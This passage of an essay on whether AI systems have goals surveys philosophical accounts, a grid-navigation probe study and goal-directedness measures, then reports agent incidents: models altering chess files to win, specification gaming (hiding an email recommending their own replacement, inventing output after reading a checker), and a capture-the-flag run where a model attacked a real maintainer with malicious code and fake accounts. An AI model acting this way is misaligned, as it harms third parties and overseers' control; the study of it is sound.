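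### Learning from what an output leads to

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the answer in how a system learned. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour controlled by a thought. A bird that tries red pellets and likes them may learn to peck whenever it sees one. Something in its visual system is correlated with red pellets, and comes to cause pecking because of that correlation. For Dretske, this is enough to make the pecking an action.

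Butlin objects that the image classifier AlexNet would also qualify, even though it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. This 2012 network learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by guessing, receiving the correct label, and adjusting itself. Because some pattern of its internal activity occurs with pictures of pandas, that pattern comes to cause the answer "panda".

Butlin attributes the difference to feedback. AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback is the right answer to each question, and the next question doesn't depend on AlexNet's last answer. In reinforcement learning, an action affects the situation that comes next, and the reward may arrive only several steps later. A system can do well only by learning to choose actions for what they make possible. Butlin proposes that this kind of learning is what makes a system an agent with goals.

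The number of actions plays no part in Butlin's proposal. He discusses programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best. He generally wouldn't call such a program an agent, even if it had a thousand levers to choose from, because pulling a lever never changes the situation it faces next. A program with only two actions can be an agent if its first choice affects what its second can achieve.

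Language models that have only learned to predict text fail this test. In training, such a model predicts the next token and is then adjusted towards the real one, and its prediction has no effect on the text that follows. Training never rewards the model for choosing tokens for what they lead to, although this would be useful when someone uses it to write, because each token then becomes part of its next input. Butlin says the same of translation programs that compare several whole sentences before picking one, since they select the most likely sentence rather than one that would influence their next input.

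Reinforcement learning can train a language model to choose words because of the result they lead to. Suppose that 30 per cent of the answers to maths problems in a model's training text begin with some working, and the rest state a result immediately. Suppose also that the model gets 80 per cent of problems right after working and 50 per cent without. If it has only learned to predict text, it will start with working about 30 per cent of the time, because people did, and get 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59 per cent right. If its developers then reward correct answers, training will push it towards always starting with working, which gets 80 per cent right. The working itself earns no reward, so the model has learned to write it because of the answer it leads to.

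Butlin mentions that developers train some models further on people's ratings, but doesn't say whether this makes them agents. He says a model can write one thing for the sake of a later one only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training and it has some way to evaluate whole sequences. Training on maths answers seems to meet both conditions if each token counts as an action. If the whole reply counts as one action and the exchange ends there, the model is in the same position as the slot-machine program.

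Butlin's account also has the drawback that a reinforcement-trained system counts as an agent, but a network trained by supervised learning to copy it move for move does not. He also denies that planning with a map supplied by a programmer is enough for agency, which would rule out the planner in the small maze. But the planner finds its way round the moved wall regardless of who supplied the map. Butlin says he isn't trying to describe the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals, so his account doesn't compete directly with the devaluation test. A model's training is good evidence about why it writes what it does, but we still have to test the finished model.

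### Desires that change with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. One theory they consider is *interpretationism*, which they associate with Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has desires if it behaves in complex ways that desires and beliefs explain best, whatever is going on inside it. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman took the same approach in their 2025 paper, *What does ChatGPT want?: An interpretationist guide*.

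Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a chatbot could have desires even though it only produces text. They point out that some language models control robots, and that text is in any case a "full-fledged action space". A person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. This seems right, but it shows only that writing is enough to pursue a goal, not that everything that writes has one.

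They take another objection more seriously. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as using various means to a single end. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess. Alternatively, a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the different answers, and the model may sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

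If each conversation is a separate agent, the model can still have a goal, though one with a narrow scope, like a chess program's goal of winning the current game. But within the conversation, the model should keep pursuing that goal when the user describes the same situation in different words. The idea that the model wants to please the user could end up explaining any answer. It would be more convincing if experimenters changed what would please the user, kept the question the same, and found that the answers changed to match.

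Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of planning in games studied by Mei and colleagues. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. When ChatGPT-3 had already played the responder, it tended to make higher offers as the proposer. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it tended to ask for less as the responder after it had played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that models can use game theory. But the results could also come from the instability they worry about, since any earlier text can affect what a model writes next. A model's offers would be better evidence of a goal if they changed with the chance of a refusal but not with the wording of the instructions.

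They regard recent models that use tools as more striking evidence, but hesitate to say that these models have desires, because a user sets the goal and each session starts without memories of earlier ones. Neither point seems decisive, since a courier's goal also comes from someone else, and a chess program doesn't need to remember its last game. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training gives models only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. A model's apparent goals may then be a mix of what it picked up from its original training text, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority. This objection is stronger, because a system whose goal keeps changing isn't reaching the same goal by new means.

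*Representationalists* such as Jerry Fodor think that having a desire also depends on internal states that play the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein expect this version of the question to be easier to answer for language models, because researchers can examine everything inside them. They leave both versions open.

Other definitions make an agent's own experience essential. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, say that an agent's actions and goals always depend on its surroundings, the ways it can interact with them, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. A cat that has taken to pushing mugs off tables meets this standard, but they concluded that the language models of the time did not. In their account, the range of possible actions limits what an agent can choose to do, but it doesn't determine how much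 of an agent something is.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello's definition concentrates on feedback. Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, argues that evolution can't prepare an organism for every situation it might meet. So it has produced some organisms that pursue goals, decide how best to do so in the current situation, and then check whether what they are doing works. This definition gives a good reason to deny that a chatbot has a goal when it answers a single question, because it never finds out whether the answer helped. The reason is weaker if the model acts, sees what happened, and acts again. (In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, also from 2025, he suggests that developers who want more human-like AI could learn from the kinds of agent that evolved before people began to coordinate through language.)

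### Four moves on a written map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave this kind of feedback to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model. At each step the model received a text map with a symbol for every wall, open square and goal, and for its own position. The prompt asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Although the model could write any text, and could reason in words first, its answer had to be up, down, left or right, the same four moves that the walkers in the small maze had.

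The researchers made 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and gave the model ten attempts at each. They counted a move as correct if it was on a shortest route to the goal. Averaged over all amounts of wall, 97.3 per cent of moves were correct on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Averaged over all sizes, 100 per cent of moves were correct on grids without walls and 66.6 per cent in the mazes.

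A planner with limited skill would show this pattern of falling scores, but so would a simple rule of stepping towards the goal whenever possible. That rule never fails on an open floor and fails more often as walls are added.

Arghal and colleagues also reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes kept the grids equally difficult, and none made a significant difference to the model's performance. A habit of moving in one direction, like the CoinRun network's habit of heading right, therefore doesn't explain the model's success. If the goals had all lain in one direction, such a habit would have failed when the grids were rotated. If they lay in various directions, the habit's effects could have cancelled out in the comparison, but a model with that habit could not have made every move correctly on open floors,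 as this one did.

### A key it needed and a key it didn't

Another set of grids had a key. In some, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to get the key first. In others there was no door, so the key was useless. A third kind had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and the researchers compared it with the same grid without the key.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
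|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Same two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

The 100 per cent success with the door shows that the model wasn't just stepping towards the goal every time, at least where the key lay in another direction. It doesn't show that the model found a new means, because the prompt explained that it must fetch the key if a door was in the way. The grids without a door are more informative, because there the model had to leave out an unnecessary step that the prompt had described. It left the key alone in 83 per cent of attempts, unlike the network that went out of its way to collect useless keys after training on levels where every key was useful.

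The key still influenced the model's moves. In these grids, 75 per cent of the model's wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included the instructions for fetching keys and opening doors even when there was no door.

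The result with two routes is harder to interpret. Taking the route with the key carries no penalty, so 67.3 per cent is not an error rate. A model with no preference would take each route about half the time, but this one might have preferred the same route even without a key. Arghal and colleagues report that the model's paths often differed between the two versions, but not how often it took that route when the key was absent. The drop in success from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent is about four attempts in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

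### Reading the map inside the model

A model may fail because it is wrong about where things are, like the planner with an out-of-date map. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called *probes*, to work out what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was correct about 70 per cent of the time. It rarely missed the goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best guess at the goal's position was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids, but it was much less accurate at locating walls.

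The researchers then treated this blurred map as what the model believed. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were correct on it. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were correct on the blurred map. These mistakes look more like errors about the grid than a lack of interest in the goal.

That figure needs some caution. On open ground, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes match an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than the probe's map, with about 87 per cent correct on the real grid, so the probe evidently missed some of the information the model had.

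A probe of the model's internal activity could predict its next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. The accuracy of the grid map recovered from that activity fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Before reasoning, the probe could also predict all of the next five moves in 7.3 per cent of cases, whereas guessing would succeed about once in a thousand times. So the model's activity seems to encode a rough map and a vague plan at first, and then mainly the next step.

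Finding a map in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activity with its activity for a grid in which the goal or the model's position was different. When they changed one layer at a time, the model's move never changed in 456 attempts. Changing every layer together always worked, but that is not very different from showing the model the other grid. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers could rewrite a particular plan and the network would follow the new one. The evidence that GPT-OSS-20B acts on an internal plan is weaker, though its behaviour with the door is good evidence that it can pursue a goal through an intermediate step.

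GPT-OSS-20B did much worse in another test, where fog hid every square until the model came within three squares of it with no wall in between. It retraced its steps unnecessarily, walked into walls, and headed for dead ends it had already seen. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, stopped walking into walls but made the other mistakes. It reasoned mostly about its current position and neglected what it had already tried. Arghal and colleagues attribute these mistakes to a lack of training on similar problems. By October 2026, Astra could find its way round a blocked passage in a simulated White House, so this was not a lasting limit of language models.

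### Effort and ability

A poor result can come from too little ability or too little effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* offers a way to separate them. The researchers first measure how well a model does each part of a task on its own, and calculate how well it could do the whole task if it used those abilities fully. They then compare this with what it actually does:

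goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than random choice.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a tower of two chosen at random would average 15 centimetres. With four blocks, always picking the tallest two would give an average of 17. The score is the model's improvement over random choice divided by the improvement it is capable of. A skilled model that could average 17 but managed only 16.5 would score 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A less skilled model that could average only 16.2, and did, would score 1.2 ÷ 1.2 = 1, because it made full use of its abilities even though its towers were shorter.

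Unlike the maximum entropy measure, this score doesn't go up simply because a task offers more actions. Full effort scores 1 whether there are three blocks or five. But the score assumes that the system has a goal and measures how fully it pursues that goal. The walker with the stored list would score 1 in its unchanged maze.

The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height, or 0.8 centimetres for an 8-centimetre block. Averaging four readings halves the error to 0.4 centimetres, and averaging sixteen halves it again, to 0.2. A model whose goal is to build the tallest tower therefore has a reason to keep measuring, though each extra reading reduces the error by less than the one before.

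Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It took no more, and the towers it built were not the best available.

Taking fewer measurements can be sensible, because a builder needs to know only which blocks are tallest, not their exact heights. In another attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, took three more readings of each of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best possible tower. Counting measurements alone would therefore be misleading. The score avoids this problem because it depends on the towers, and most models built worse towers than their measuring skill allowed.

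Long conversations can also make language models less accurate. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers gave the Gemini models the parts of the task one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings, so conversation length may explain part of its result.

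In other tasks, the models had to divide all the blocks between two towers of roughly equal height. In one version, a fifth of their actions went wrong at random, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on this version, although neither did the task perfectly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than the others at the larger task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about a model.

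Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

A model can score low without having a weak goal, because its developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and either aim would discourage repeated measuring. The researchers point this out and compare it to how people and animals weigh their goals against saving energy. So a model may be pursuing several goals at once, and the score measures only how much the goal in the prompt counts.

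These models date from April 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the results of their own actions, which made them hard to test. The scores help show how the method works, but they don't describe current models.

### Can anyone measure a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goals objectively, also describe a problem with agents that respond to each other. Suppose two mice are looking for the same cheese, and each can smell it and see which way the other goes. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To work out what the first mouse wants, an observer needs to know what it thinks the second wants, which depends on what the second thinks the first wants, and so on. The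 calculation soon becomes impossibly large.

This is a problem for measuring goals among people and groups of AI systems, but it doesn't show that the mice have no definite goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. An experimenter can also simplify the situation by testing one mouse alone, as Arghal and colleagues did with their model.

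They accept that taking a system's abilities into account could, in theory, help with some of their earlier examples. For example, the formula for the block tasks gives a better answer for a mouse in a grid without cheese. Random wandering, the mouse's actual behaviour and the best possible behaviour all get no cheese, so the score is 0 ÷ 0. That is undefined, so it can't be mistaken for evidence that the mouse wants nothing.

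Internal evidence is another way to answer them, since a probe can sometimes show that a model walked into a dead end because it was wrong about the map. But Rajcic and Søgaard object to internal evidence as well, because different systems, or different parts of one system, might pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a probe trained on one may not detect the goal in another. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that looks for something yellow may in practice be looking for cheese, though nothing in its head represents cheese.

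They also tested the idea by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then training further classifiers to identify from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which is a good warning against expecting every system to carry a readable label for its goal. But this test was much harder than the grid and Sokoban tests, which examined a single network's activity while it worked on a problem and compared that activity with what the network then did.

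The example of the yellow object is more worrying, because looking inside the mouse could never settle whether it is after cheese or yellow things. An experimenter could find out by offering the mouse a choice between yellow soap and white cheese. Internal evidence helps explain why a system failed, but telling which of two ends it is pursuing usually requires a situation where the two ends would lead it to act differently.

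Rajcic and Søgaard also describe research on mice whose brain cells seem to track progress through a task without picking out a particular goal. They take this to mean that an animal can behave in a goal-directed way without explicitly representing the goal. Similarly, probes in the grid study could estimate the model's distance from the goal to within about three steps, as well as the goal's rough position. Both findings are compatible with the view that a goal requires flexible choice of means, because a traveller who knows only whether she is getting closer to the station can still turn back when the road leads away from it.

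The useless key is a good candidate for the kind of test they think is missing, a test of how behaviour changes under different constraints. If the model picks up the key only because it is nearby and looks relevant, it should stop when told in the prompt that keys do nothing. If it is pursuing the key as an end, it should keep doing so even when the key is well out of the way and every extra step counts against it.

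## Language-model agents with tools

In the grid tests, a language model could only move up, down, left or right. Developers can give a model many more possible actions by connecting it to a browser, or to a command line, where it can read files, run programs and write new ones. The task in the prompt can stay the same as the number of possible actions grows, and the model may then complete it in a way the prompt's author never considered.

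### Told to win at chess

Chess programs never face a choice between winning by any means and winning by legal moves. In 2025 Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish, of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, gave language models that choice by telling them to win a losing game against Stockfish and giving them access to the computer it was running on.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the results. In a substantial fraction of trials, the reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, altered the stored position or other files instead of losing. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they act. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't reason this way, tried similar things only after the researchers told them normal play would not succeed.

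The language models could cheat because they had access to the computer. Stockfish could only make legal moves, so it could not have cheated, whatever its goal was. But the larger action space doesn't explain why o1-preview cheated unprompted and GPT-4o didn't, since both had that access.

Giving GPT-4o the hint resembles a detour test, because the researchers told the model that the usual route was closed, and it then looked for another. But the hint may also have suggested that the researchers wanted something other than normal play. They could test this by giving the same hint in a game the model could easily win. A model that alters the files to win should then leave them alone, but one that is following a suggestion should still alter them.

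The study settles only part of the dispute over chess programs, because that dispute was about a language model trained only on good chess moves. Palisade's models had much broader training and were instructed to win in the prompt. Their behaviour shows that such a model can pursue an end beyond the board, but not that a narrowly trained model would do the same.

### Cheating when it pays

Palisade used a single game. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) call it a toy setting in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, and built eight settings of their own to study *specification gaming*, in which a model does something that scores well on its developers' or users' measure but that they don't intend.

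In one setting, the model sorts a user's emails into ones to read and ones to ignore. One email, from a colleague, recommends a replacement for the user's email assistant, which is the model itself. In a second version, the colleague recommends a replacement for a different assistant, the one in the chat program Slack. The score is the difference between how often the model hides each email, so a model that hid the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent would score 20 points. A model that hides all product recommendations scores zero, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what hiding the email would achieve. This control works like the one Adams and Dickinson used when they gave rats two foods and spoiled one.

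In another setting, a model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only that every answer is present and correctly formatted. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of the missing article.

All the leading models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed their tasks at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. The team also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed its task more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

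Much of the training used coding problems, so the larger increase in cheating on coding tasks could come from the models repeating tricks that worked in training, which would be close to a habit. But cheating also increased in the other settings, where tricks for passing code tests would not help. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the untrained models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

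The team varied how much the models reasoned to test whether gaming was impulsive or purposeful. More reasoning should reduce gaming if it is an impulse that a model would reject on reflection, and increase it if the model games its task because it has worked out that this will score well. Every model gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but for three of the six the difference was within the margin of error, and each model had at least one setting where the trend reversed. The two Claude models gamed at their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, in proportions that differ between models and tasks.

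### Inventive or well read?

Other experiments test whether language models can invent a new use for a tool. *MacGyver* (2023) is a collection of everyday problems that require using ordinary objects in unusual ways, and the models of the time often proposed physically impossible steps. *EscapeBench* (2024) puts models in text versions of escape rooms, where they have to find and combine tools. The models tested made little progress without hints. Models have improved so much since then that these results are a poor guide to what current ones can do, but success on such tests would still be hard to interpret.

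The main difficulty, as with Betty the crow, is that we don't know the agent's past experience, since nobody can list everything a language model has read. Its training text probably includes thousands of stories in which someone uses a shoelace as a rope or a coin as a screwdriver. Players have also written for decades about how to cheat at computer games, so altering a saved chess position may be a familiar action in a new setting rather than a new means.

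Two other confounds from the animal experiments apply. An agent at a command line usually sees an error message when something fails, so it can proceed by trial and error, and it may have practised the separate parts of a solution during training.

An experimenter could reduce the problem of familiarity by inventing materials that no text describes, such as a cord that shortens when warm, and counting only the first attempt. The control that Rutz and colleagues proposed for Betty would also help. If a model uses the cord just as often when the task doesn't require it, the cord is probably triggering the action. However, using a familiar means is not evidence against having a goal, so these controls matter more for deciding whether a model is inventive than whether it is trying to achieve something.

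### A flag and a stranger's software

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran *capture-the-flag* exercises with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In these exercises, a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do.

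According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which targets third-party software to reach its users. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

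The exercise became a detour test by accident. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. Since the ordinary routes were closed, Mythos 5 went outside the network and through a stranger's project. Creating an account, like Sultan's gnawing at a board, makes sense only as a step in a longer sequence.

### Telling the model that its target is real

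During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explained the attack. An agent on a long task can take in only so much text, so it periodically continues from a summary of its work. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, then let the model continue from there. They simulated the results of all its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

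The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. In a separate copy of the situation, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it went on with the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

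The prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples, whereas the information about the maintainer never did. Mythos 5 may simply have been after the flag and given little weight to the maintainer's interests. But the information gave it two reasons not to attack: the attack could hurt a real person, and it was less likely to lead to the flag if the maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. An agent that cares only about the flag could ignore the possible harm, but it should respond to the lower chance of success, as a rat presses less when pressing no longer makes food more likely.

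It would help to edit the summary in two separate ways. One version could describe a real maintainer whose software the target network uses, and the other a simulated maintainer whose software the network doesn't use. An agent that chooses its means only to capture the flag should attack in the first case but not in the second.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although people who use these assistants have such files too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models used these arguments less, so a lack of ability doesn't explain Mythos 5's use of them. The researchers call this "motivated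 reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the assigned task, though they note that this is difficult to analyse.

A model can make one-sided errors without having a motive. Exercises of this kind usually are simulated, so a model that expects a simulation will tend to mistake real things for simulated ones. Two findings suggest that expectation wasn't the only cause. As the task went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. In a similar incident in one of its own tests, which Anthropic described in September, separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single results without the preceding context were much more likely to judge them real. That context included both the description of the exercise and the work already done, so it could have affected the model's expectations as well as its motives.

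### Eight models in the same scenarios

AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises. The prompt named an in-scope target, and a summary of earlier work described failed attempts to solve the exercise. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also looked at what the models wrote when they didn't go through with an attack.

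| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
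| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

All eight models faced the same scenarios, so the number of available actions can't explain why their rates ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. The models' stated reasons are at least as informative as the rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might have taken an easier route. A model that drops a plan for this reason is choosing its means by their expected results. Opus 5 usually stopped even when the attack might have worked, so it too could have been pursuing the flag, but within limits.

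A model's stated reasons may be incomplete or wrong, and some models questioned whether the setting was real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning made-up results. The newer Anthropic models often raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended), whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the lower rates is due to better behaviour and how much to better detection of tests.

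### Ordinary tasks

A cybersecurity exercise requires a model to break into something, so it may exaggerate how readily models ignore limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

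A Korean summary on a PyTorch forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), adds that the cases described in detail arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Anthropic classes most of them as *persistence*, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. According to the summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

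These actions meet James's criterion because Claude changed the means while keeping the same end. They also show why developers don't want flexibility alone. A person who finds that a document costs money can pay, look for a free version, ask for permission, or report that the document isn't available. All of these are sensible, but only some achieve the original end. An agent that never considers reporting failure has the goal just as surely as one that does, but it is more dangerous to use.

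### Three explanations

One explanation for all these incidents is that the models were pursuing the goal they had been given, and Anthropic's September assessment supports this. It covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 needed an account with an outside service and found another way to get one when its first attempt failed. When it noticed signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes wrote that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. One would expect this from an agent that checks little besides whether a step will work.

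Ambiguous instructions could also be to blame. The prompts in those four cases told Claude that it had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. It therefore seems to have attacked originally partly because it misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

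Ambiguity explains less of Mythos 5's behaviour. In AISI's 100 exercises, the prompt named the target, yet Mythos 5 still tried to attack someone else in 60 per cent of runs. In AISI's replay, it often said correctly, when asked, that the attack was out of scope, but it carried on if nobody asked. Anthropic's replays of its own case had similar results, but the model stopped once the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

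The remaining explanation is that models have learned in training to keep going. A model that earns rewards for finished tasks, and nothing for a well-judged refusal, will learn to try again whenever something blocks it. The rise in specification gaming after reinforcement learning fits this explanation. However, Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training and found no single cause. Such reasoning appeared in training runs but didn't become more common as training went on. AISI also considers its evidence about the effects of training indirect.

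This explanation is compatible with the first, because a trained disposition to persist can be why a model keeps pursuing a goal, just as a courier's training can be why he keeps looking for the address. Habit is supposed to be the opposite of acting for a goal, but this disposition differs from the habits of Adams's overtrained rats, which consisted of one fixed response. An agent disposed to "try another way" still has to find another way and judge whether it will lead to the end. The disposition would count against a goal only if the model kept trying things after they had stopped serving any end.

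### If the flag were guaranteed

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent intends an outcome. Roughly, it does if it would be just as happy to do something else that was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend its destruction.

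For example, suppose a flag is worth 10 to an agent, an attack has a 20 per cent chance of getting it, and the effort involved subtracts 1 from the value of attacking. Attacking is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and stopping is worth 0, so the agent attacks. If stopping were guaranteed to produce the flag, it would be worth 10 and the agent would stop, so the agent attacks in order to get the flag. If stopping were instead guaranteed to cause the maintainer the same harm as the attack, it would still be worth 0 and the agent would still attack, so the harm is a side effect.

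The test also applies to intermediate steps. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee, and show that it intends to get the beans and to prevent anyone from switching it off first, because it would skip either step if the result were guaranteed. By the same reasoning, an agent that creates fake accounts to get its code accepted intends the maintainer to accept the code, even if it doesn't intend to harm him. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes what lawyers call *indirect intent*, which covers side effects that a person knows are almost certain.

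Intentions depend on what the agent believes. In one of their examples, Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him in that way. Similarly, an agent that believes the maintainer is a character in an exercise doesn't intend to deceive a real person. This is a problem if the agent adopted that belief because it made the attack look acceptable. The test ignores how the agent formed its beliefs, so applying it leads to a milder judgment of an agent that has talked itself into a convenient mistake.

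The experiment in which rats pressed less once food came whether or not they pressed was a weaker form of this test. AISI's replays changed the information Mythos 5 had about the maintainer, but it still had to find the flag, so the replays don't show what it would have done if the flag had been guaranteed.

To test whether the model attacks in order to get the flag, an experimenter could leave the task unfinished and tell the model, credibly, that the organisers will release the flag in an hour. An agent that attacks to get the flag should wait, unless it also cares about speed, whereas one that keeps busy while a task is open should carry on. Ward and colleagues allow for agents with several reasons by guaranteeing several outcomes together, so an experimenter could also remove the value of speed. Giving the model the flag immediately would be a weaker test, because an unfinished task might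 trigger persistence as a conditioning box triggers pressing, and handing over the flag would remove that trigger along with the reason to act.

### Lessons from apes

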